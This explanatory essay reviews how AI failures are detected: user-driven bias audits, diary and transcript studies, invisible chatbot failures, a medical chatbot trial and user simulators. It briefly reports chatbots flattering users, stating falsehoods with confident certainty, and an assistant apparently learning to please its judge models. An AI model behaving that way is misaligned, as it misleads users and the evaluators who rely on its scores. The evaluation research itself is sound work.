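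Shen and colleagues say Twitter missed the bias because users did things with the crop that the team had not foreseen. That explanation fits the mosque case better than the crop, because Twitter's own test also put two faces in one picture. Twitter more likely missed the bias because its test was too small. If "4 per cent" means that the algorithm chose the white face 54 times in 100 instead of 50, a test of 200 trials had only about one chance in five of detecting the bias, because luck alone can easily move the result by 7 points in either direction (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/200)). Twitter's users could together run far more trials.

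The users were right that the algorithm was biased, but their most popular posts, like the screenshots of Google's AI Overviews, were poor evidence of how large the problem was. Anyone judging by those posts would have thought the algorithm nearly always preferred white faces, but its average preference for them was slight.

Shen and colleagues distinguish faults that one example can reveal from faults that require a comparison. When Google Photos labelled a user's Black friends as "gorillas", people could recognise the fault without knowing how often it happened. But when Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, found an advert beside her own name that suggested she had an arrest record, she had to search for many other names before she could say whether the adverts discriminated. Ordinary users are well placed to find faults of the first kind, but they often lack the time or statistical knowledge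 to establish the second.

### Attention and proof

Whether an everyday audit succeeds also depends on how many people join in. In January 2019, more than a year before Madland's post, a Twitter user pointed out that a preview for an article about four AI researchers had cut off the heads of both women but neither man. Hardly anyone joined in. When Twitter eventually investigated, it checked 100 pictures each of men and women and found that about 3 per cent of crops missed the head, usually focusing instead on something like the number on a sports shirt. It found no evidence that the algorithm focused on women's bodies. However, if a crop went wrong for one woman in a hundred, a sample of 100 women would have a 37 per cent chance of containing no examples (0.99¹⁰⁰).

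The complaints that become widely known are not always the ones users can prove. Small business owners suspected that the review site Yelp was hiding good reviews of businesses that refused to advertise. They compared their experiences on Yelp's own discussion forum, and the accusation became widely known, but nobody proved it and the lawsuits failed. Booking.com guests had a much stronger case, because the site displayed a score of 2.5 out of 10 even when they gave a hotel the lowest mark on every question. They could warn each other only in their hotel reviews, and the warnings reached few people. Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1.

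Shen and colleagues found their cases partly by searching news and social media, so their collection probably leaves out audits that nobody noticed. That makes everyday auditing look more effective than it is.

### Where people look for faults

*Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-part study of how people look for harmful bias when no scandal prompts them. Each of the 23 participants first spent about an hour looking for it in Google Images while thinking aloud. For the next 14 days, 22 of them kept a diary of problems they met online, with a screenshot of each and a note of whom it might harm. Groups of three to five then discussed some of the reports.

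The diaries contained 160 reports, 86 from deliberate searching and 74 from everyday use. Participants drew on their own lives in deciding where to look. A plus-size participant noticed that pictures of a "group of people" showed few larger bodies. Another searched for "maid" because of a film about Black maids. Many compared searches, such as "good neighborhood" and "bad neighborhood", and learned more than they would have from either search alone.

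Panel members will therefore tend to find the kinds of fault they have already met, and they can also see faults that are not there. Some participants predicted a bias, found little evidence of it and still concluded that they had been right. Participants also disagreed about what counted as bias. One thought the results for "beautiful woman" represented every race, while others saw hardly anyone with darker skin. When the results included a single picture of someone from an under-represented group, some participants took it as evidence that the results were fair and others as evidence that they were not.

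Many of the reports would have been hard for a company to act on. Only 77 of the 160 both linked the problem to an algorithm and described it as harmful. In the workshops, one group could not tell whether some pictures of earrings came from a search or an advert. Another wanted to know whether YouTube had chosen videos to suit the person who reported them, which depended on settings and viewing history that a screenshot doesn't show. Personalised feeds make this worse because two users may never see the same output. *Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems* (Wu and Xian, 2024) describes a tool to help people audit their feeds and lists users' limited understanding of algorithms among the obstacles.

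### From one person's opinion to a systematic test

Someone whose harmless comment disappears from a website can tell that the filter made a mistake, but not whether it makes the same mistake regularly. To find out, they would have to label thousands of comments and compare their labels with the filter's. For *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues built IndieLabel, a tool that predicts most of those labels from a small number that the person supplies. They tried it on the Perspective API, which Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes as a widely used content-moderation algorithm that labels how toxic a text is.

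Streaming services use the same technique, collaborative filtering, to recommend films that people with similar tastes enjoyed. Many people had rated comments for the classifier's training data, and Lam and colleagues used each person's ratings instead of the average. In a simple version, the predicted rating for comment *i* is Σ *sᵥrᵥᵢ* / Σ *sᵥ*, where *rᵥᵢ* is rater *v*'s score for that comment and *sᵥ* is how closely that rater has agreed with the user on other comments.

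Suppose a gay man wants to know how the classifier treats friendly comments that contain the word "queer". He rates a few comments from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very toxic). Two other raters have scored a comment he hasn't rated. One agrees with him closely (*s* = 0.9) and gave it 0. The other rarely agrees with him (*s* = 0.3) and gave it 4. The tool predicts that he would rate it (0.9 × 0 + 0.3 × 4)/1.2, or 1. If the classifier gives the comment 3, the tool lists it as a likely error. The tool also highlights topics on which the classifier seems to do badly by his standards. He can then read the doubtful comments himself and write a report with examples.

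Seventeen people without technical training tried IndieLabel. They found problems that expert audits had already identified, and some that had received less attention. For example, the classifier was too lenient on veiled hatred that reinforces stigma and too strict on slurs that the insulted groups have reclaimed.

The predictions depend on who is in the pool of raters. If hardly any of them shared the gay man's view of "queer", his predicted ratings would move towards everyone else's, and the tool might show no disagreement. This is more likely for smaller groups. The method also works only if the developer kept each rater's scores, and it can search only the comments in the test set, so it would miss a new insult.

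### Asking users how it went

With a chatbot, the user's purpose matters as much as the text of the answer. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that collects both. After a ChatGPT conversation, the user fills in a short form about what they wanted, what happened and how it went, rates their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and adds a link to the conversation. The system uses the link to fetch the full transcript. Users can later view and delete their reports.

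In a two-week trial, 26 college students submitted 206 reports, 194 of which still had a working link. Two researchers read each student's notes before the transcript and counted a failure only if the notes or the rating suggested that the student had not achieved their goal. Average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, yet the researchers counted 23.1 per cent of the conversations as failures.

One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4 out of 5 and noted that the answers were "helpful, but wasn't accurate about 10% of the time", which neither the transcript nor the rating would have shown. Students also seemed to mind wasted effort more than mistakes. The average rating was 2.60 when repeated attempts failed, 2.80 when ChatGPT misunderstood the request and 3.57 when it got facts wrong, though only seven conversations were in the last group.

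Conversations with at least one follow-up message failed 30.0 per cent of the time, compared with 12.0 per cent of those without. A company that treats long conversations as a sign of interest may therefore be counting some of its failures as successes. Long conversations don't necessarily cause failure, because a bad answer gives people a reason to write again and hard tasks such as coding, where four-fifths of conversations had a follow-up, take more messages anyway.

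Students chose which conversations to report, and Ojewale and colleagues asked them to leave out sensitive ones, so the 23.1 per cent failure rate does not generalise to all student use. The method also leaves out every error that the user didn't notice. One student asked for 25 reputable sources, checked them and found that only four were useful. A student who used all 25 without checking them would have reported a success.

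### Failures that users never mention

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to count the failures that users do not point out. They used AI models to look for problems in 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat. The models found a failure in 63 per cent of conversations. Of these failures, 79 per cent were invisible, meaning that the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12 per cent were visible, and 9 per cent were mixed, because the user reacted to one problem and missed another. A company that searched its logs for complaints and corrections would have found, at best, about a fifth of the failed conversations.

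In the first stage, three of the models read each conversation and checked each turn for 63 possible signals. Fifty were chatbot behaviors, such as contradicting itself, and 13 were user behaviors, such as repeating a request. In the second stage, a model received only a short summary of these signals and judged whether the conversation had failed, whether the failure was visible, and what type it was. The published figures are based on Claude Opus 4.6's judgments.

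Three types of invisible failure were each more common than all the visible failures together:

- In a "walkaway", the conversation stops before the user's problem appears to be solved.
- In a "silent mismatch", the chatbot does a plausible job of the wrong task. Someone who wants a CV for bar work might get a polished one for office management.
- In a "confidence trap", the chatbot states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it.

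Less common types include conversations that repeat without making progress and conversations where the chatbot contradicts itself without acknowledging it. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where a programmer can run the code and see it break. Silent mismatches were typical of creative writing. A low complaint rate may therefore mean only that users cannot easily check the answers.

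### How far to trust the 79 per cent

The walkaway was the most common type and is also the least certain, because a user who stops writing may have got what they wanted. Potts and Sudhof call it the hardest type to identify. In their checks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged the conversations directly and agreed on whether a walkaway had occurred only 49 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.16, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

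When both models worked from the summary of signals instead, agreement rose to 91 per cent and kappa to 0.81. These figures measure agreement between the models, not how often either was right about what a user wanted. Working from the same summary can make two models agree more often, and both may still be wrong.

Conversation length also affects the result. In 63 per cent of conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no opportunity to complain about the reply. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share of failures fell from 79 to 50 per cent. The lower figure is a fairer estimate of how often users who keep writing let a failure pass. Even then, an "invisible" failure is one the user wrote nothing about, and they may still have noticed it. The student with 16 follow-ups, for example, knew that some answers were wrong and put up with them.

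The claim that most failures leave no complaint in the log is much safer than the claim that 63 per cent of conversations failed. The models tagged 49,368 failures as invisible and 13,189 as visible or mixed. If half of those tagged invisible were false alarms, the failure rate would drop from 63 to 38 per cent of conversations, but 65 per cent of the remaining failures would still be invisible. Nearly three-quarters of those tagged invisible would have to be false alarms before invisible failures stopped being the majority.

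WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of its single-message requests to four later models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rate was 41.7 per cent for the original answers and under 10 per cent for the new ones, but some problems became more common. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave people more than they had asked for in 27.9 per cent of its answers, up from 17.2 per cent in the originals.

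A large improvement is easy to believe, but its size is less certain because Opus graded its own answers along with the others. Potts and Sudhof suggest that the WildChat grading may have worked well partly because the graders were so much more capable than the models that wrote the answers. That advantage disappears when a model grades its own answers, since it may not recognise a mistake it was capable of making. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user ever saw the new answers.

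The 41.7 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the 63 per cent failure rate in the full sample. If the 2,000 requests were typical of single-message conversations, about 98 per cent of the longer conversations would have to contain a failure for the overall rate to reach 63 per cent. Either the 2,000 requests were unusually easy, or the models flag a failure in almost any long enough conversation.

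Potts and Sudhof both give the company Bigspin AI as an affiliation, and they recommend that developers use their list of failure types to monitor products. They have published their code and data, so other researchers can check a sample of the labels by hand.

### Who answers, and what they can judge

Approval ratings from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons depend on which users click. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 answers satisfy the user. If 1 per cent of satisfied users and 5 per cent of dissatisfied ones press a button, the company receives 90 thumbs up and 50 thumbs down, an approval rate of 64 per cent. If most dissatisfied users leave and only 0.5 per cent press the button, it receives 90 and 5, a rate of 95 per cent, even though the answers are equally good. Changes in the rating over time are also hard to interpret, because moving the button or adding a reminder can change who responds.

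Users can also rate only what they are able to judge. The father can say whether the advice about paracetamol was clear and kind, but not whether the dose was right, because he asked without knowing it. Users can give a thumbs up to confident mistakes and to flattery, which matters more when a company also trains its model on those ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

People's identity and experience affect how serious they think a fault is. In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) showed 2,197 people image search results, including some that earlier research had identified as biased. Participants from marginalised gender or sexual-orientation groups tended to rate the results as more harmful. There was no similar pattern for race. Experience of discrimination also affected the ratings, as did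 having friends or relatives from marginalised groups.

A company that ranks faults by average severity rating will therefore get different priorities from different panels. It could report the ratings of the people a fault affects separately from everyone else's, as the pharmacy could have done with interruptions. But the result for race suggests that members of an affected group may not all see a fault the same way, and that one person may not be able to speak for the rest.

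Complaints and incident reports can come from more people than ratings do, because an affected person can make one without having used the system. The woman in a fake sexual image can report it if she finds out that it exists. A deckhand whom the bank turned down has less to report, since he sees the refusal but not the income figure that led to it. DeVos and colleagues make a similar point about software that helps officials make child welfare decisions, where the officials are the users and the families bear the consequences. The number of reports also doesn't show how common a failure is, since twenty complaints about a chatbot could reflect twenty failures or twenty thousand. Someone also has to check that the reports are genuine, as the faked Google screenshots showed.

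### The work of reporting

Much of this work falls to people the systems have already treated badly. DeVos and colleagues found it easier than expected to recruit people from marginalised groups, probably because the subject mattered to those people. They invited every man who completed the recruitment form and still ended up with about half as many men as women. Nobody who applied described themselves as very conservative. A company that relied on volunteers would probably get a similar group, and would be asking the people with most reason to be tired of the problem to document it without pay.

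The task can be unpleasant as well as slow. One participant, asked to find a picture of a beautiful woman, searched for "women" because they expected the fuller phrase to bring up mostly white women and swimsuit models. Another had reported harmful posts on Facebook and Instagram and said that "it still doesn't go anywhere". If nothing happens after a report, users may not report the next fault, and the company may mistake the lack of reports for improvement.

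Payment solves part of this problem. DeVos and colleagues paid up to $75 per person, and participants submitted slightly more than seven diary reports each on average, even though the payments stopped after six. Twitter offered rewards in 2021 for finding bias in its cropping algorithm, but Shen and colleagues note that such schemes rely heavily on people with technical skills. They also worry that rewards could weaken the motives people already have for reporting faults. Telling people what became of their report would cost less.

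User notes and expert review miss different things, so it makes sense to combine them. Users can note that an answer was no use for their purpose, and an expert who reads the same transcript can find errors that the user believed.

| Method | Detects well | Tends to miss | Cost to the organiser | Burden on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday auditing | offensive or absurd outputs, faults that a small test missed | how common a fault is, problems that attract no attention | almost nothing until the company has to respond | high and unpaid |
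| Interviews and diary studies | faults tied to personal experience, and why they matter | faults outside participants' experience, rare errors | payments, plus many hours of researchers' time | moderate, usually paid |
| End-user audits with IndieLabel | repeated disagreements between one person and a classifier | views that few raters share, new kinds of input | building the tool, keeping each rater's scores | a small set of labels, then checking and writing up |
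| Transcripts with users' notes (MonitrLLM) | answers that look fine but did not serve the user's purpose | errors the user believed, conversations too private to share | running the system, reading transcripts by hand | a short form after each conversation |
| Ratings and thumbs-up buttons | sudden changes in satisfaction | convincing errors, flattery, users who leave | very low | one click |
| Complaints and incident reports | serious harm, including to people who never used the system | harm that people cannot see or trace to the system | checking each report | high, often soon after the harm |
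| AI models reading logs | possible failures that nobody mentioned | what the user wanted, what happened afterwards | fees for the models, checks by hand | no effort, some loss of privacy |

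## Do tests without real users predict how people will fare?

Users leave many faults unreported, so developers have good reason to look for them before release. Many pre-release tests involve no real users. A tester gives the model an exam question, or has a second model play the user, and scores the answers. Health advice is a good subject for checking whether such tests work, because many people now ask chatbots for it. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32 per cent of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41 per cent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

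### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 1,298 adults in the UK acted out medical scenarios. In one scenario, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

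Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Naming at least one condition on the doctors' list counted as a correct answer to the second question. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or no chatbot. The control group, which had no chatbot, could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service site. Each group gave 600 responses.

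When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent.

The control group did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing an action and significantly better at naming a condition. Its odds of naming one (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times as high, which works out to naming one in roughly 45 per cent of responses. Because the trial compares chatbots with ordinary web searches, it does not show that a chatbot is worse than no help.

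Choosing the right action probably matters more to a patient than identifying the condition, where the score fell from 94.9 to 34.5 per cent. Someone who goes to hospital with the wrong illness in mind will still see a doctor. On choice of action, people using the models scored only about 12 points lower than the models alone, partly because the models alone were wrong nearly half the time. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap in identifying conditions. People named 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that listed more when answering alone had more chances to match the doctors' list.

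### Where the right answers went

The transcripts show that the right answer could disappear at two points in a conversation.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one while talking to a person | Chose the right action alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations, roughly 26 percentage points less than when they were given the whole scenario. Participants included one in at most 34.5 per cent of their answers. So in at least half of the conversations where the model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's answer did not include one.

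To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users added more symptoms later, so in at least nine conversations the model never received all the information it needed. One participant with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came.

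A doctor would have asked the patient questions. In an older study of 80 new hospital outpatients, cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), doctors read the referral letter and questioned the patient, then reached a diagnosis that agreed with the final one in 66 cases. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a health assistant that asked specific clarifying questions in 96 per cent of conversations. People who tried it on their own health questions found it more helpful than an ordinary chatbot and better suited to their situation, although they had no clear preference about which to use next time. The study measured satisfaction, so it cannot show whether the extra questions led to better decisions.

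The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. In two others, the model focused narrowly on a single minor term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model gave part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number, although everyone in the study lived in the UK.

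In one example, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the person who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important clue. GPT-4o should still have told both to seek emergency care, since the other symptoms can also mean meningitis.

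The second loss came when people had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Of the conditions in participants' answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, so people did little better than if they had picked at random. Some judged the suggestions by the model's manner, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A model could help more by indicating which suggestion is most likely and what would rule out the others.

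### What exams and simulated patients predicted

Bean and colleagues checked whether two common kinds of test would have predicted these results. For the first, they gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions about the conditions in the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60 per cent, but their scores had little relation to how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on a topic while fewer than 20 per cent of the people using it succeeded. An exam question supplies a complete description of the patient and a list of possible answers, so it does not test either of the steps at which the conversations failed.

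The second test replaced the participants with a language model, GPT-4o, acting as a user simulator. It received each scenario, was told to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and to use simple language, and then consulted one of the three models. In 300 simulated conversations, GPT-4o named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time and chose the right action 57.3 per cent of the time, both well above the results for people.

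The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only 2 or 3 points higher, and the margins of error were about as large as the estimates. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. Ten scenarios per model are too few to measure a relationship precisely, but a developer who relied on these simulations would have had little idea which scenarios would give people trouble.

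### Newer models and other trials

The data date from August to October 2024, and the models tested are now far behind the best available. Participants were also only acting as patients. They had no pain to describe and nothing to lose from a wrong answer, so they may have tried less hard than real patients would. But they also had a clear written account of their symptoms to copy from. It is unclear which difference matters more.

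Better models would probably reduce some errors, but a person can still leave out the key symptom or ignore the right suggestion. The closest study to a repeat of the trial is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. It randomly assigned laypeople to use either an internet search or an AI model, which was DeepSeek according to the website Syfrah. The registry lists this study as completed, but its results do not appear to be public yet.

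The other recent evidence is indirect. *CARE-Bench* cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, a newer consumer product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 per cent of cases that people could have managed at home. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* adds that in borderline cases the advice usually became less urgent when the description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms. Testers can therefore write some complications of ordinary life into a scenario, but because no real users took part, the test could not show what patients would have done with the advice.

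A first clinic study of a Google chatbot did involve real patients. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one under the safety rules set beforehand, but in up to six conversations they corrected the chatbot or added something it had missed. By the rule of three, the true rate of such stops could still be about 3 per cent, even with none in 98 conversations. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the patients were better off with the chatbot.

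Outside medicine, *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) randomly assigned people who were looking for live events to different search tools. Those who used a chatbot got either gpt-4.1-mini or one of two much newer models, gpt-5.2 and gpt-5.4. The newer models did not measurably improve what people found. Chat worked as well as the other tools for people who wanted a specific event, but people who were just browsing valued their results less. Choosing an event is very different from deciding whether to seek emergency care, but the experiment shows that a more capable model does not always help its users more.

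In some trials people have gained a lot from AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which half of 68 students had access to a language model. Those with access put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3 per cent of students with the model were right and none of the others were. The students could recognise a good suggestion. The diseases were also hard to identify without help, whereas the Oxford scenarios involved common conditions that ordinary websites already explain well.

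Expertise does not guarantee a gain, however. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Doctors may also follow a model when it is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports this problem alongside a gain in accuracy.

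The design of the tool matters too. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* compared ChatGPT with Ada, an app made for assessing symptoms. People's choice of care improved from 53.2 to 64.5 per cent correct with Ada, but barely changed with ChatGPT, going from 54.8 to 54.2 per cent. Most of Ada's advantage came from cases that people could safely manage at home. Even so, when people started with a wrong answer and Ada gave them the right one, they switched only 37 per cent of the time, which testing Ada without users would not have shown.

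### How user simulators work

A trial with people takes time to organise, so many developers use simulators instead. For example, to test an airline's chatbot, a developer tells a language model to play a customer who wants to move a flight to Tuesday and will not pay more than $100. A program passes messages between the simulated customer and the chatbot until the customer ends the conversation or it reaches a length limit. A fixed rule or another model then scores the chatbot's performance.

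In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), Wang, Geng and colleagues write that simulators are fast and cheap, reduce the need for private data, and can replace some expensive A/B tests. Simulators also allow tests on a scale that would be difficult with people. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) used 37,200 synthetic examples to test how well a health chatbot followed medical flowcharts.

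A developer can also choose which users to simulate. *DischargeBench* (2026) tests how well models explain instructions to patients leaving hospital. It has 320 virtual patients, 20 for each of 16 groups of diseases, with a balanced mix of personalities and levels of health literacy. Recruiting that mix from real wards could take years. Testing every model with the same simulated user also makes comparisons fairer. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) uses one model to play the patient and tests whether nine others give in to the patient's mistaken beliefs, so no model scores worse because it faced a more stubborn patient.

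Cost is a weaker argument for simulators than it may seem. The Oxford researchers paid participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and collected the data in under eight weeks. The doctors' time and the analysis would have added to the cost, but a company that spends millions on training a model could afford such a study.

### Customers who are too helpful

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how closely simulators resemble people. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from customers of an airline and an online shop. A simulator normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the part in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and compared them with 31 simulators on the same tasks. The people and the simulators all dealt with the same agent, built on GPT-5.2.

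The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four compare the simulator's behaviour with people's: communication style, the amount of information in each message, how customers express uncertainty, and how they react when things go wrong. For each feature, such as the share of polite messages, the score is 2 × min(*M*, *H*)/(*M* + *H*) × 100, where *M* is the simulator's rate and *H* is the human rate, so identical rates score 100. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages and people in 15.3 per cent, which gives a score of about 48.

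The fifth score compares the agent's success rate with the simulator to its success rate with people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and measured the gap between the two rates at each level. They averaged the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks, and subtracted the result from 100. The sixth score compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the agent.

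| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | One group of people against another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 31.5 | 87.4 |
| Information in each message | 86.6 | 84.4 | 97.9 |
| Uncertainty and clarification | 74.5 | 74.6 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 72.4 | 93.5 |
| Task outcomes | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 73.7 | 97.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 76.0 | 71.2 | 92.7 |

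DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator overall. People often wrote short messages and left the agent to ask for details, whereas simulators tended to give a name, an email address and an order number all at once. People also complained more directly when the agent was unhelpful. Wang and colleagues found a related difference in conversations about planning trips, meals and new skills. The 146 people in their study tended to work through a plan step by step, while simulated users more often asked for the whole plan at the start.

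The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people but in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers, whose helpfulness made it look better. A developer who relied on the simulator with the highest success rate would expect about 22 failures in 100 tasks, compared with about 36 with people.

The table also shows why a single index can mislead. GPT-4o's style was very unnatural, but its score for task outcomes was the highest of any simulator in the paper's main comparison and almost as high as the score for one group of people against another. A developer who only wants to predict how often the agent succeeds might reasonably choose GPT-4o over DeepSeek-V3.1, but one who wants to know how the agent handles an angry customer should look at the separate scores.

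Success on τ-bench does not mean that the customer was happy. The benchmark checks whether the agent left the company's database in the expected state. People judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some may have missed database mistakes that would have caused trouble later. When GPT-5.1 was the judge instead, it rated the agent as far more human-like than the people who had talked to it did, and overestimated how willing they were to use it again.

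### Programmers and writers

In a customer-service test the goal is fixed in advance. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) studied more open-ended requests for help with coding and writing. They took 5,000 WildChat conversations of each kind, had a model summarise what each user wanted, and gave these goals to 24 simulators. A model then described how each real or simulated user had behaved, including how they made requests and responded to answers. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters, using a method similar to Clio's.

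The researchers measured the gap between real and simulated users with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½ Σ *P*(*c*) log(*P*(*c*)/*M*(*c*)) + ½ Σ *Q*(*c*) log(*Q*(*c*)/*M*(*c*)), where *P*(*c*) and *Q*(*c*) are the shares of real and simulated users in cluster *c*, and *M*(*c*) = (*P*(*c*) + *Q*(*c*))/2 is their average. The divergence is zero when the two groups are distributed identically across clusters. Between two sets of real users, it was 0.028 in coding and 0.020 in writing. Between real and simulated users, it was 0.246 for the best coding simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.411 for the best writing simulator, UserLM-8b.

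When Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated users, it reproduced much of the back-and-forth of real coding sessions. Its simulated users asked for alternatives, rejected solutions and pointed out errors, as real users do. It failed to reproduce people who write tersely, give orders and treat the exchange as a transaction. It also produced users of a kind rare in the real conversations, who greet the chatbot, praise it enthusiastically and say goodbye. A chatbot tested only on these simulated users might handle a three-word command badly without anyone finding out.

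The measured gap may overstate how unrealistic the simulators are. The real users were talking to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, while the simulated ones were talking to a newer assistant, and real people might also behave differently with that assistant. But the summaries could make a test less realistic, because they give the simulator information from the start that a real user may have worked out only along the way.

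Using several simulators helps a little. When Mehri and colleagues drew conversations at random from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, the gap in coding fell from 0.246 to 0.226. But many simulators behave so similarly that agreement among five may provide little more evidence than a result from one.

### Learning from real conversations

The simplest way to try to fix these faults is to ask the simulator to behave more like a person. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a new prompt based on their findings, some of its habits became more human. But over 50 tasks, its User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average gap in task outcomes grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. This was one small attempt, so a better prompt may exist.

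A more promising method is to train the simulator on what people actually wrote. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of a small assistant. One copy was trained in conversations with a model prompted to play a user, and another with a model trained on WildChat users' messages. Two other models scored the conversations, and training reinforced whatever scored well. The researchers then asked 283 people to write something, such as a blog post or a personal statement, using two of the assistants side by side and choosing the better answer at each turn.

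People preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat-trained simulator to the original 58.1 per cent of the time. They preferred the one trained with the role-playing model to the original only 50.6 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Yet that second assistant's score in conversations with the role-playing model had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. A developer who looked only at the simulated test would have seen a large improvement that did not show up in users' preferences.

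Even the more realistic simulator exaggerated the gain from role-play training. In conversations with it, the assistant trained by role-play scored 72.9, compared with 60.9 for the original. This is probably because the same two models judged the conversations in training and in this test, so the assistant may have learned to give responses that those models score highly. A more realistic simulated user cannot correct that bias.

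Training a simulator on real conversations may help only with similar conversations. UserLM-8b, which was trained on WildChat, came closest to real users in Mehri and colleagues' writing tasks, but those tasks also came from WildChat. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, it scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent instead of playing the customer. A bank could not assume that a simulator trained on people writing stories would behave like its customers. Another approach keeps the real openings of past conversations and tests only a new model's next response.

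Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare many versions of an agent, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area. If the versions rank differently with people, the developer knows not to trust the simulated results. This check would have caught the role-play-trained assistant quickly, since each comparison in Suh and colleagues' study needed only about a hundred people.

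### Cases that are unsafe to try on people

The strongest argument for simulators is that they can replace people whom a test could seriously harm. No responsible researcher would ask someone in a suicidal crisis to try an unproven chatbot, but researchers can run that conversation with a simulated patient many times without endangering anyone. However, these are also the cases where it is hardest to check whether the simulation is realistic.

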